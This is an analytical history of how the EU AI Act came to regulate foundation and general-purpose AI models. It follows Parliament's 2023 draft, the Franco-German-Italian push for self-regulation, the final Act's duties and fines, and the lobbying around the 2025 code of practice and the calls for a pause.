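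Over the following months Parliament dropped the high-risk label for general-purpose AI and created separate, lighter duties for foundation models. But in May Altman told reporters in London that he had many criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI could "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the warning and said the company had no plans to leave.

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The new Article 28b, in the text from the European Parliament (2023), applied before a developer released a foundation model, whether alone or inside a product. The developer would have to:

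- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document those that remained;
- use only datasets under suitable controls, including checks of their sources and possible biases;
- design and test the model for appropriate performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity, and for whether people can correct it;
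- limit energy use and waste once technical standards existed, and build in ways to measure consumption;
- write technical documentation and clear instructions for the companies that build on the model;
- set up a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

The developer would have to keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years. Developers of models for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, would also have to make sure that people knew they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted training data.

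This was much better for the software firm with the hiring tool. OpenAI would have to check its model for bias and supply usable documentation even if it had never considered the model's use in hiring. If a foundation model was built directly into a high-risk system, a revised Article 28 also required the model's developer to give the system's provider any technical access or other help the provider needed to comply. The firm and its suppliers would have to agree in writing on what each must hand over. Under Article 28a, a large supplier could not hold a start-up to unfair terms imposed without negotiation, such as a term making the start-up bear the supplier's fines under the Act. These articles addressed the weakness of relying on contracts while still protecting trade secrets.

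Under the Council's text, developers had duties if their model could be put to a high-risk use, but they could avoid them by excluding such uses in the instructions. Parliament's text attached duties to the model itself, so developers could not escape them by forbidding certain uses. These duties were milder than those for high-risk systems, and developers needed neither a licence nor an authority's approval to release a model.

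Parliament's text set no compute threshold, so a start-up that published a modest foundation model under an open licence would have had the same basic duties as OpenAI. Chander had the opposite objection, that the text covered much less than Parliament's earlier work on general-purpose systems. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, researchers at Stanford University compared existing models with the draft duties in Article 28b and found that developers rarely disclosed enough about their data, computation and deployment to comply.

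By September 2023 Microsoft was praising Parliament's approach as "more targeted" than the Council's, while trying to loosen the duties. It wanted to exempt models that a developer had not placed on the market and to delete the references to independent experts, although Article 28b named them only as an example of a suitable method. Google stayed closer to the original argument, wanting rules only for the most capable foundation models, and only when someone deployed them for high-risk uses.

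## "Protect European challengers": France, Germany, Italy and the final AI Act

Parliament's draft duties would have bound European developers as well as American ones. In 2023 Europe had two developers that hoped to compete with OpenAI. Mistral AI, a Paris start-up whose founders came from Meta and Google, raised €105 million within weeks of opening that spring, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. It had about twenty employees. Aleph Alpha, a German company, raised $500 million later in the year. Both argued that EU rules could stop them from catching up. By November the governments of France, Germany and Italy had taken their side, and the AI Act came close to failing.

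### Why newcomers might need lighter rules

Documenting a model, testing it and running a quality management system takes roughly the same work whether the developer has twenty employees or, like Microsoft, over 200,000. If the work took five people, it would occupy a quarter of Mistral's staff. Imposing the same duties on every developer would therefore help the companies that were already ahead.

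On 30 June, two weeks after Parliament's vote, executives of some 150 European companies warned of such costs in an open letter to the EU institutions, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The signatories included Mistral's three founders, the heads of Siemens, Renault and Danone, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. They objected that Parliament's text regulated foundation models heavily regardless of their use. They expected the costs and liability to drive innovative companies abroad and investors out of European AI, leaving Europe less productive than the United States.

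The signatories also thought it was too early for detailed rules, since nobody knew much about the real risks of generative AI or how companies would make money from it. The Commission's 2021 proposal had missed general-purpose models, and detailed requirements written in 2023 might also become outdated. The signatories wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to an EU expert body, which could change them quickly and would consult industry. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, who favoured binding rules, recommended a similar approach the following year, but with much closer supervision of each company.

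Relying on American models carries a risk too. The signatories expected language models to replace search engines and become everyday assistants, which would give the countries with the best models cultural as well as economic influence. A European hospital that builds its services on a foreign model also depends on the supplier's prices and willingness to stay in Europe. Sam Altman's short-lived warning in May that OpenAI might leave had shown that a supplier might not stay, so a government planning ten years ahead had good reason to want a second one at home.

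The signatories still accepted legal duties for developers. They supported a duty of care, labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before release, and wrote that these "must be enforced". Cédric O, a former French digital minister who helped start the letter and advised Mistral, took a more extreme position, writing that the draft in effect prohibited European language models from emerging. That claim is hard to believe because the draft required neither a licence nor official approval, though the cost of complying would have depended on how much testing the authorities came to expect.

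### Three tiers

Spain held the Council's presidency in the second half of 2023, and looked for a compromise that would put the heaviest duties on the biggest developers. Its plan for the trilogue of 24 October had three tiers:

- Every developer of a foundation model would document the model and its training, and record the results of its own tests.
- Developers of "very capable" models would also have approved outsiders attack the model to find its weaknesses (external red-teaming), accept independent audits and maintain a system for reducing risks. Training computation would determine which models these were.
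- General-purpose systems with very many registered users would form a tier of their own.

The Future Society, a policy organisation, expected about ten developers to fall into the "very capable" tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Mistral and Aleph Alpha would probably face the lightest duties, at least until they became successful.

Microsoft and Google had both wanted Brussels to regulate uses of AI, but they disagreed about the tiers. On 13 October, Microsoft asked the governments to cover only the most capable models, which would have exempted all weaker ones. The public first heard of the tiers on 17 October, so Microsoft seems to have known about the closed negotiations days earlier. Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models, comparing the plan to regulating the details of how a car is made instead of crash-testing it.

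Google's comparison is a good argument against a threshold based on computation, which measures the computing used to train a model and not what the model can do. But manufacturers crash-test cars before selling them, and the test is the same wherever the owner plans to drive. The comparison therefore supports testing models more than it supports regulating only their uses.

On the day of the trilogue, Aleph Alpha, two other AI companies and an association of the European AI industry responded in the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). They feared higher costs and delays but didn't oppose tiers as such. They rejected using computation to separate the tiers because they believed it had no bearing on risk, and that a threshold based on it would need constant updating and be easy to get around.

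They proposed to divide models by openness instead. Every developer would have to document its model and test it internally. Developers that published the model, an account of its risks and a guide to responsible use would have no further obligations. Developers that kept the model closed would also need external red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards, and would have to inform the firms that built on it. OpenAI would have come under close supervision whatever the size of its models, while Mistral, which had published the parameters of its first model in September, could have avoided most of that supervision.

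The Forum's plan would have exempted developers from the outside tests if they published their models. This makes sense for bias and other ordinary faults, since outsiders can look for them in an open model, but much less sense for a model that could help someone build a weapon, since nobody can recall the copies.

### The walkout

The meeting on 24 October seemed to bring an agreement close. Parliament's negotiators dropped the idea of equal duties for all foundation models, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). On 5 November Spain circulated a draft that would require developers of the most powerful models to register them in an EU database, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. The two sides still disagreed about who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do so within 18 months of the law's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the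 definition in the law itself.

On 7 November Spain proposed that the Commission alone should investigate developers for breaches of certain duties. The Commission could demand access to models and would arrange adversarial tests of "high-impact" ones, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

Within days, France, Germany and Italy came out against putting any such duties in the law. At a technical meeting on Friday 10 November, Spain no longer had a clear mandate from the other governments, and Parliament's representatives left the room together, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). One of them was Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* reports him saying that he would have put the chance of success that day at 10% at most.

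Spain couldn't simply outvote France, Germany and Italy. Votes in the Council depend partly on population, and the three countries have nearly half of the EU's people. Table.Media expected that statutory rules on foundation models would not get a sufficient majority without them.

### Self-regulation, but mandatory

The three governments circulated their alternative on 18 November in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They wrote that the risks of AI lie in its applications, so the Act should regulate general-purpose systems, the products people use. For foundation models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed tiers.

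The mandatory part was a model card, a document that each developer would publish about each foundation model. It would include the number of parameters, the intended uses, the known limits, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A new AI governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. Other companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected breaches.

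The governments wanted no sanctions during an initial observation period, so a developer that ignored the code would have faced few other consequences for a long time. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during that period without correcting the breaches, the EU could study the failures, assess the likely effects of penalties and then introduce them.

The governments opposed tiers even though tiers would have spared their own companies the heaviest duties. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, they feared that customers would trust the smaller European developers less if a code bound only the large, mostly American ones. A bank might well prefer a model that outsiders have tested to one that nobody had to test. But if customers value the tests, the duties partly benefit the companies bound by them, and a European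 developer could volunteer for the same tests.

The joint paper was also milder than what many European companies had accepted. The governments did not ask for enforceable safety tests before release, which the executives who signed the June letter wanted, or for external red-teaming of closed models, which Aleph Alpha had endorsed.

### The reply

Opponents thought the plan would protect a few developers but harm everyone who used their models. Jascha Bareis made this argument on Verfassungsblog and also saw no point in competing with China by copying its lack of safeguards. The United States was placing requirements on its own developers too. Less than three weeks before the joint paper, President Biden had ordered them to report safety tests, though only for models larger than any then in use.

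AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November that dropping foundation models from the Act would be "a historic failure". The next day Agnès Callamard, Amnesty International's secretary general, called the choice between innovation and regulation a false one, according to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023). According to Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and other organisations had already argued in a brief that the law should cover a general-purpose model throughout its life and not exempt its original developer. The brief had 57 other signatories.

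The economic dispute was over which European companies needed protection. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Corporate Europe Observatory that Europe was far more likely to produce applications built on American foundation models than rivals to those models. If he was right, most European AI companies, like the small firm with the hiring tool, needed technical information from OpenAI and would have to negotiate for it under a weak law. Even the European AI Forum, with Aleph Alpha among its co-signatories, wanted the law to make closed developers share such information.

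The two groups' interests were largely compatible. Documentation costs a developer little compared with training a model, and it is what downstream firms need most. Outside testing and audits cost more, but the Spanish plan had required them only of companies that could easily afford them. The newcomers' fear was reasonable mainly as a concern about growing into the higher tier.

### The December deal

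On 19 November, the day after the joint paper, the Commission offered a compromise. Taylor Wessing reports that it kept two levels of duties but made them lighter. Every developer would produce a model card. Developers of models with systemic risk would have extra monitoring duties, and the Commission would initially identify these models by their training computation. It would also draw up non-binding codes of practice. The Commission replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and didn't mention sanctions.

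The joint paper angered Parliament's side, and one of its officials called it "a declaration of war" (Euractiv, *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models*, 2023). But its negotiators were open to some compromise. Brando Benifei had acknowledged on 15 November that leaving the details to later decisions might break the deadlock, though he didn't want this (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*). Parliament's negotiators later said they could accept a code of conduct if the law also contained basic obligations, such as a duty to supply technical information (Agence Europe, *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*). Carme Artigas, the Spanish state secretary for AI, was also willing to change the rules for foundation models if transparency remained.

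The last trilogue began on 6 December. By early the next morning, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, the negotiators had provisional terms for general-purpose AI. The Commission would keep a list of models with systemic risk, and developers would publish detailed summaries of their training content. Police use of AI took longer to settle, and the two sides agreed on the whole law only on 9 December.

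Each side got part of what it wanted. France, Germany and Italy failed to keep the duties out of the law, prevent two levels of duties or postpone the creation of fines. But the duties for developers of ordinary models are close to the model cards the three governments had proposed. Parliament had wanted these developers to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but the final Act requires this only at the higher level. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) judged the three governments largely successful and believed that GPT-4 was the only model above the final threshold at the time. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the result "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, was pleased with the late improvements.

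### Access to ministers, and Microsoft's investment

The two companies had excellent access to their governments. Corporate Europe Observatory counts 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023, including with Chancellor Olaf Scholz, the economy minister Robert Habeck and the digital minister Volker Wissing. Andrulis also attended a cabinet retreat in August, where he met the entire government. In papers that the German campaign group LobbyControl obtained, Aleph Alpha insisted on rules for applications and none for models, which became Germany's position. The company's demand is hard to reconcile with the statement it signed in October.

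A little over two months after Mistral was founded, it met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department. President Emmanuel Macron invited Mistral to dinner along with Dust, another French AI company. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and heard the head of state make an announcement based on it the next. His post, as Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it, doesn't mention the AI Act.

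Cédric O was France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. That year he said Europe needed more regulation, even if its rules then differed from America's. A year later he was Mistral's main lobbyist and sat with Mensch on the government's advisory committee on generative AI. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government and from owning shares in tech companies, and his Mistral shares reportedly earned him €23 million. The group cites no finding by the authority that he broke these conditions.

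The meetings and jobs are documented, but their effect on policy is inferred. This effect is plausible for Germany, where the government's position closely matched the company's request. But both governments also had their own reasons for wanting a national AI industry. In April 2023, before the 12 meetings, an internal memo in Habeck's ministry recommended raising the ministry's profile in AI. Ministers who hoped for a European rival to OpenAI had good reason to listen to the companies trying to build one, even without skilled lobbying.

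In February 2024, two months after the deal on the AI Act, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral, investing €15 million and agreeing to offer Mistral's models on its servers. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the companies had already been planning the partnership during the negotiations. He reported that many people involved had noticed Microsoft, Google and other large companies lobbying less towards the end, when Mistral was arguing against regulation. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft.

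The investment doesn't prove that it was. Microsoft invested little compared with the €105 million Mistral had raised in its first round alone, and in October Microsoft had asked for rules that the joint paper opposed, those on the most capable models. Microsoft would still have gained from weaker rules, whoever obtained them. The partnership is stronger evidence against the argument about independence, because Europe's most promising developer now relied partly on an American company to reach its customers.

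### What the final Act requires

The final Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 56 and fines for their developers in Article 101. The duties in Article 53 apply to every such model. The developer must keep technical documentation of the model's training, testing and test results, and give it to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. It must prepare separate information for firms that want to build the model into their own products, explaining the model's abilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rightsholders' refusal to let their works be used, and publish a summary of the training content using the AI Office's template. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

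Mensch had said that the Act should not force him to disclose business secrets. The technical documentation does not become public, and Article 78 requires the authorities to keep trade secrets confidential.

An open-source developer needn't prepare the technical documentation or the information for other firms, and one outside the EU needn't appoint a representative, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). To qualify, the developer must use a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and share the model, and must publish the parameters and information about the model's design and use. The developer still has both copyright duties. The exemptions don't apply to open models with systemic risk.

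The small firm with the hiring tool thus has a right to information about OpenAI's model. But if the firm builds on a weaker model, that model's developer has no duty under Article 53 to look for bias against women or repair it. Article 28b would have required both. The documentation must describe methods for detecting bias only if the developer used any.

#### The duties for systemic risk

Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk, as set out in SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024). The developer must evaluate the model by recognised methods, including adversarial testing. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks across the EU, including those from the model's development, release and use. Finally, it must report serious incidents and possible remedies without undue delay, and protect the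 model and the hardware it runs on.

The definition of systemic risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights that could spread widely through the companies using the model. Serious discrimination by a leading model could therefore qualify, not only weapons or a loss of control, but the risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models.

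The Act doesn't require developers to obtain a licence or wait for approval. Once a European standard exists, a developer that follows it will be legally presumed to comply with the obligations it covers. Following the code of practice doesn't create that presumption.

#### Crossing the threshold, and contesting it

Suppose Mistral planned a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. By the formula given earlier, training it would take 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the Act's threshold of 10^25. Under *Article 52* of the Act, Mistral would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model would cross the threshold, even if training had not finished.

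With the notification, Mistral could argue that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Mistral would have to prove this, and if the Commission found the argument insufficient, it would classify the model as having systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It considers criteria such as the model's measured abilities and number of users, so part of Spain's third tier survived. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with detailed new reasons, and must wait another six months to ask again if the Commission refuses. The Commission publishes a list of all models with systemic risk. It can change the threshold as technology develops, which partly answers the complaint that a fixed number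 would soon be out of date.

#### Fines

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that deliberately or negligently breaks these rules, gives false information, or refuses access to its model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, a seventh of the €105 million Mistral raised in its first round. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, but investors in a small company may still worry about the maximum.

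The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. That year it also adopted detailed rules, published on EUR-Lex, for obtaining access to models, using independent experts and conducting proceedings over fines. Firms that build on a model can complain to the Commission if they think its developer has broken Articles 53 to 55 (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). The firm with the hiring tool can now complain if OpenAI won't give it the information it needs.

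### The four texts compared

In the Council column, "high-risk rules" means the requirements for high-risk systems after the Commission had adapted them to general-purpose AI.

| Duty | Council text, December 2022 | Article 28b, June 2023 | Joint paper, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose systems with possible high-risk uses, unless the developer excludes those uses in good faith | All foundation models | All foundation models, without tiers | All general-purpose models, with added duties for systemic risk |
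| Where the details are | A later act of the Commission | The law | A code of conduct | The law, with a code of practice as a guide |
| Technical documentation | Yes | Yes | A model card | Yes, except for open-source models without systemic risk |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Yes | Yes, with further help for high-risk systems | The model card | Yes, with the same exception |
| Training data | High-risk rules | Controls on sources and bias | Results of bias studies on the card | A description in the documentation |
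| Copyright | None | A summary of protected training data, for generative models | None | A copyright policy and a summary of training content |
| Reducing risks | High-risk rules | Yes | Left to the code | Only for systemic risk |
| Testing | High-risk rules | Yes | Results of security tests on the card | Existing results in the documentation; compulsory adversarial testing only for systemic risk |
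| Cybersecurity | High-risk rules | Yes | Some security information on the card | Only for systemic risk |
| Reporting serious incidents | No specific duty for general-purpose models | None in this article | None | Only for systemic risk |
| Energy use | None | Measure and limit it | None | State it in the documentation |
| Sanctions | Fines | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

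## "Accept the law, contest its detail": the EU code of practice and the calls for delay

The AI Act became law in August 2024 without settling what developers would have to do in practice. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it and reduce the risks, but does not specify which dangers the developer must look for, whether outsiders must take part in the tests, or how many days a company has to report an accident. The code of practice would settle those details. It turns the general duties of Articles 53 and 55 into working rules, as the Washington think tank CSIS explains in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. A company that had failed to keep models out of the law could still gain a good deal by changing a few words of the code, and so could its opponents.

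Signing the code was voluntary, but even developers that did not plan to sign had reason to care about its wording, because the Commission suggested that non-signatories compare their own measures with the code's.

### Thirteen drafters and their workshops

The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, chose 13 independent experts to write the code. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning; Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament; and Markus Anderljung, whose 2023 paper had proposed safety standards and possibly licences for frontier models. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025. The first draft drew 354 written responses and the second 336, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues,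 2025).

Companies that develop models also met the drafters in separate workshops. The drafts mention these workshops but don't describe what happened in them. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl tried to find out from insiders and confidential lobby papers, and published the results as *Coded for Privileged Access*. Fifteen of the reported invitees, nearly half, were US companies. About 350 other organisations could attend only working-group meetings and crowded plenaries. They had to submit questions beforehand for other participants to vote on, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. During meetings they could react with emojis but couldn't speak or write comments.

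The investigators' sources said the other participants never received the minutes of the developer workshops, despite a commitment to share them. Civil-society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. By then, according to Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19, the organisers were saying only minor changes were possible.

In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders" in the process. They were outnumbered, but they could explain in small meetings why a measure was impractical, and rights groups could neither hear the explanation nor answer it. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain pointed out that the Act didn't oblige the AI Office to include civil society at all. The Office also had a decent reason to meet developers separately, since they know how the tests are run, but that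 doesn't explain why the minutes stayed private.

### The developers' objections

Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and Google and Microsoft wrote that the requirements went beyond the scope of the Act. The clearest example is outside testing. Under the first draft, signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing any model with systemic risk. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* noted that the Act doesn't provide for such audits. The Act's preamble mentions outside testing only as something to use where appropriate.

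The companies were right that the drafters had added something, but adding detail was the drafters' job. A company that disliked the result could decline to sign the code and show compliance another way. That choice is less free if the Commission treats companies that don't sign more strictly.

Developers also feared that compulsory outside assessment would in effect become an approval system. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) replied in its notes that a company would submit the results only when it released the model, and could disagree with the assessors as long as it recorded the disagreement.

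Confidentiality was another complaint. Each signatory would write a "Model Report" for the AI Office, giving the results of its risk assessment and its reasons for releasing the model. The first draft required this report to match the one the company used for its own internal decision. Some respondents objected that company lawyers would then insist on approving research into risks before staff could start it. The objection was a good one, as was OpenAI's similar warning in 2022 that the Council's text rewarded developers for not looking for misuse. The drafters accepted the objection and dropped the requirement. The second draft also let companies remove sensitive commercial information from published versions of the report.

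Other objections were weaker. For example, some developers complained about having to estimate a model's computation before training it. The drafters answered that nobody starts such an expensive training run without a reasonable estimate of how much computation it will need.

The companies had a strong case on timing. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, but the drafters finished ten weeks late, 23 days before the duties began to apply. That left very little time to set up a testing programme and find outside evaluators. But part of the delay came from objections to the text. In *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, blamed the delay on resistance from several stakeholders.

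### The four texts compared

The second draft had 21 commitments, the third 18 and the final code 12. Much of the reduction came from merging and tidying. The third draft also dropped the second draft's numerical targets, such as giving outside researchers access to a released model within 30 days of a request. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, judged the third draft's safeguards "considerably diluted from the first draft". The table shows that they were diluted on some subjects but not on others.

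| Subject | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | The same, with automated research counted under loss of human oversight | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation | The same four |
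| Outside evaluation before release | Sufficient independent testing | Only if the developer cannot show that the model adds no risk, or lacks the expertise to assess it | Required, with narrower exemptions | Required, unless the model is similarly safe to a compliant one or no qualified evaluator is available |
| Checks on datasets from other companies | Copyright due diligence before signing a contract | Due diligence, with assurances from the supplier or sampling of the data | Reasonable efforts to learn how the supplier collected scraped material | No separate measure |
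| Serious incidents | Reports to the AI Office, with near misses in one measure | Reports without undue delay, near misses encouraged | Reports to the AI Office | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

#### Discrimination leaves the list

The second draft's entry on "large-scale, illegal discrimination" covered models that pass unlawful patterns to many products built on them, as in the hiring tool example. As a signatory, OpenAI would have had to treat this as a systemic risk, look for it and reduce it.

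Google and Microsoft used identical wording in papers sent to national governments to ask for discrimination to become an optional risk. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two rivals coordinated their positions. The identical wording is unlikely to be an accident, but a trade association could have supplied it to both companies.

The third draft moved discrimination to a list of "other types of risk for potential consideration". Developers needed to examine a risk on this list only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Van der Geest objected that developers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed their "great concern" in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible.

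There was a legal argument for the move, since the Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also rank women below men. But a broader reading is also defensible, because a leading model's faults spread furthest. The drafters switched from the broad reading to the narrow one after two of the largest developers had asked for it, which suggests but doesn't prove that the request was the reason.

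The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) kept discrimination off the compulsory list of systemic risks. A signatory must still consider a wide range of possible risks, including those to fundamental rights, and decide which are systemic for its model. OpenAI must therefore consider discrimination, but the code requires it to test for and reduce the risk only if it concludes that the risk is systemic. The AI Office can dispute OpenAI's conclusion.

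#### Outside evaluation

The second draft of the code, in December, eased developers' duties on outside testing, but the March draft reversed much of that change. Under the second draft, a company could do all its testing itself if it had a skilled testing team and its model was much like others on the market. A company that did need outside testers but found none after an honest search could rely on its own assessment and explain why. The drafters were trying to satisfy both respondents who wanted stricter outside tests and those who wanted such tests to be entirely voluntary.

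The third draft made it harder for developers to excuse themselves, as the Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledged in a statement that also complained of dilution. Industry bodies still called the external assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May in *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*.

The final code lets a developer skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, judged by such evidence as benchmark results. The second is when it can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption may matter more, because few organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and those few can't test every new model at once. If more evaluators appear, fewer developers will be able to use it.

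#### Copyright

An industry paper from BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter. EU law lets companies copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved the rights. Online, owners usually reserve their rights with robots.txt, a small file used to ask automated programs to stay away from a site. Under all the drafts, developers were to obey such files. Deciding what to do about data that somebody else had collected was harder.

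Under the second draft, a developer buying a dataset would ask the supplier for assurances about its copyright status and judge whether they were plausible. Without adequate assurances, it would examine random samples. Google and Microsoft objected that this reversed the burden of proof. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) only required the developer to make reasonable efforts to learn whether the supplier's scraping program had followed robots.txt, and reading the supplier's website could be enough. The final code has no separate measure for bought datasets, a gap that lawyers at the firm William Fry criticised, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*.

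The rule on pirate sites also narrowed. Under the second draft, signatories would have avoided "widely known" pirate sites. From the third draft on, the rule covered only sites that a European court or public authority had recognised as infringing. The Swedish rights-holders' group Rättighetsalliansen warned in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* that, because court cases take so long, developers could take material from many other pirate sites in the meantime.

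In the third draft, Peukert and Castets-Renard kept the ban on copyright-infringing uses, which signatories would write into their terms of use, and exempted only open-source models. Corporate Europe Observatory overstates one change when it describes the draft as replacing this ban with a promise of reasonable efforts. The draft weakened a different commitment, which had asked developers for their "best efforts" to stop a model from memorising and reproducing protected works. It now asked only for "reasonable" efforts, aimed at repeated infringement. The final text is firmer on this commitment, since it requires technical safeguards against infringing output.

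Authors wanted a list of the works used in training, which no draft offered. Nina George of the European Writers' Council said that without one, authors could not file complaints or check whether developers had respected their reservations.

#### Incident reports

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The second draft of the code repeated those words and said signatories should concentrate on incidents that are easier to identify, such as deaths, damage to critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. That list omitted one category in the Act's definition of a serious incident, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Developers could therefore make little effort to find unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool, even though it could count as a serious incident.

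The final code gives deadlines for the first report, counted from when the developer learns of its model's involvement:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model's parameters;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

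Fundamental rights are therefore back in the incident rules, though discrimination is not among the risks developers must assess. The code also has developers keep incident records for five years, up from 12 months in the second draft. However, developers can report only the incidents they find out about.

### Who signed

More than two dozen companies had signed the code by early August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. By then the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the national governments, had approved it as adequate. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe.

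Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. He had a point about the detail. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse, while the code demands extensive measures against it. But the Act already requires developers to reduce systemic risks, and a developer that takes this duty seriously will have to address misuse even without a code. Refusing to sign also adds to Meta's legal uncertainty, since it must now show compliance in its own way.

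The code's three chapters can be signed separately, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the one on safety and security. It called the copyright rules an overreach, and has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on copyright and documentation. The choice suits a company that accepts tests for catastrophic risks but wants to keep its training data private.

A company could sign the code and still object to the law. A week before the final code appeared, Mistral, which later signed it, asked the EU to suspend the duties altogether.

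### The request for a two-year pause

On 3 July 2025, more than 45 business leaders published an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the duties for general-purpose models, due that August, and the requirements for high-risk systems, due in August 2026. Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) reports that the signatories included the founders of Mistral and Black Forest Labs and executives of Mercedes-Benz, Lufthansa and Siemens Energy. They belonged to the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition assembled by the American investment firm General Catalyst. Dozens of European start-ups had sent a similar appeal a few days earlier.

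They complained of unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex rules. Hugo Weber of Mirakl, a French e-commerce software company, told Sifted that his firm was comfortable with 90% of the Act. He had three worries:

- Nobody could say how much a company may change an AI system before it becomes the system's legal provider.
- Regulators in 27 countries might interpret the Act differently, and a company of Mirakl's size could less easily afford to satisfy them all than a tech giant could.
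- American developers might withdraw their best models from Europe, leaving European customers behind.

The first two are good reasons to delay the rules for high-risk systems, which national authorities enforce, but they hardly apply to the rules for models. Only the Commission enforces those, so there is one interpretation, and two weeks later it published its guideline on when a company that modifies a model becomes a developer. The worry about losing American models does apply to the rules for models, but most of the big American developers signed the code within a month.

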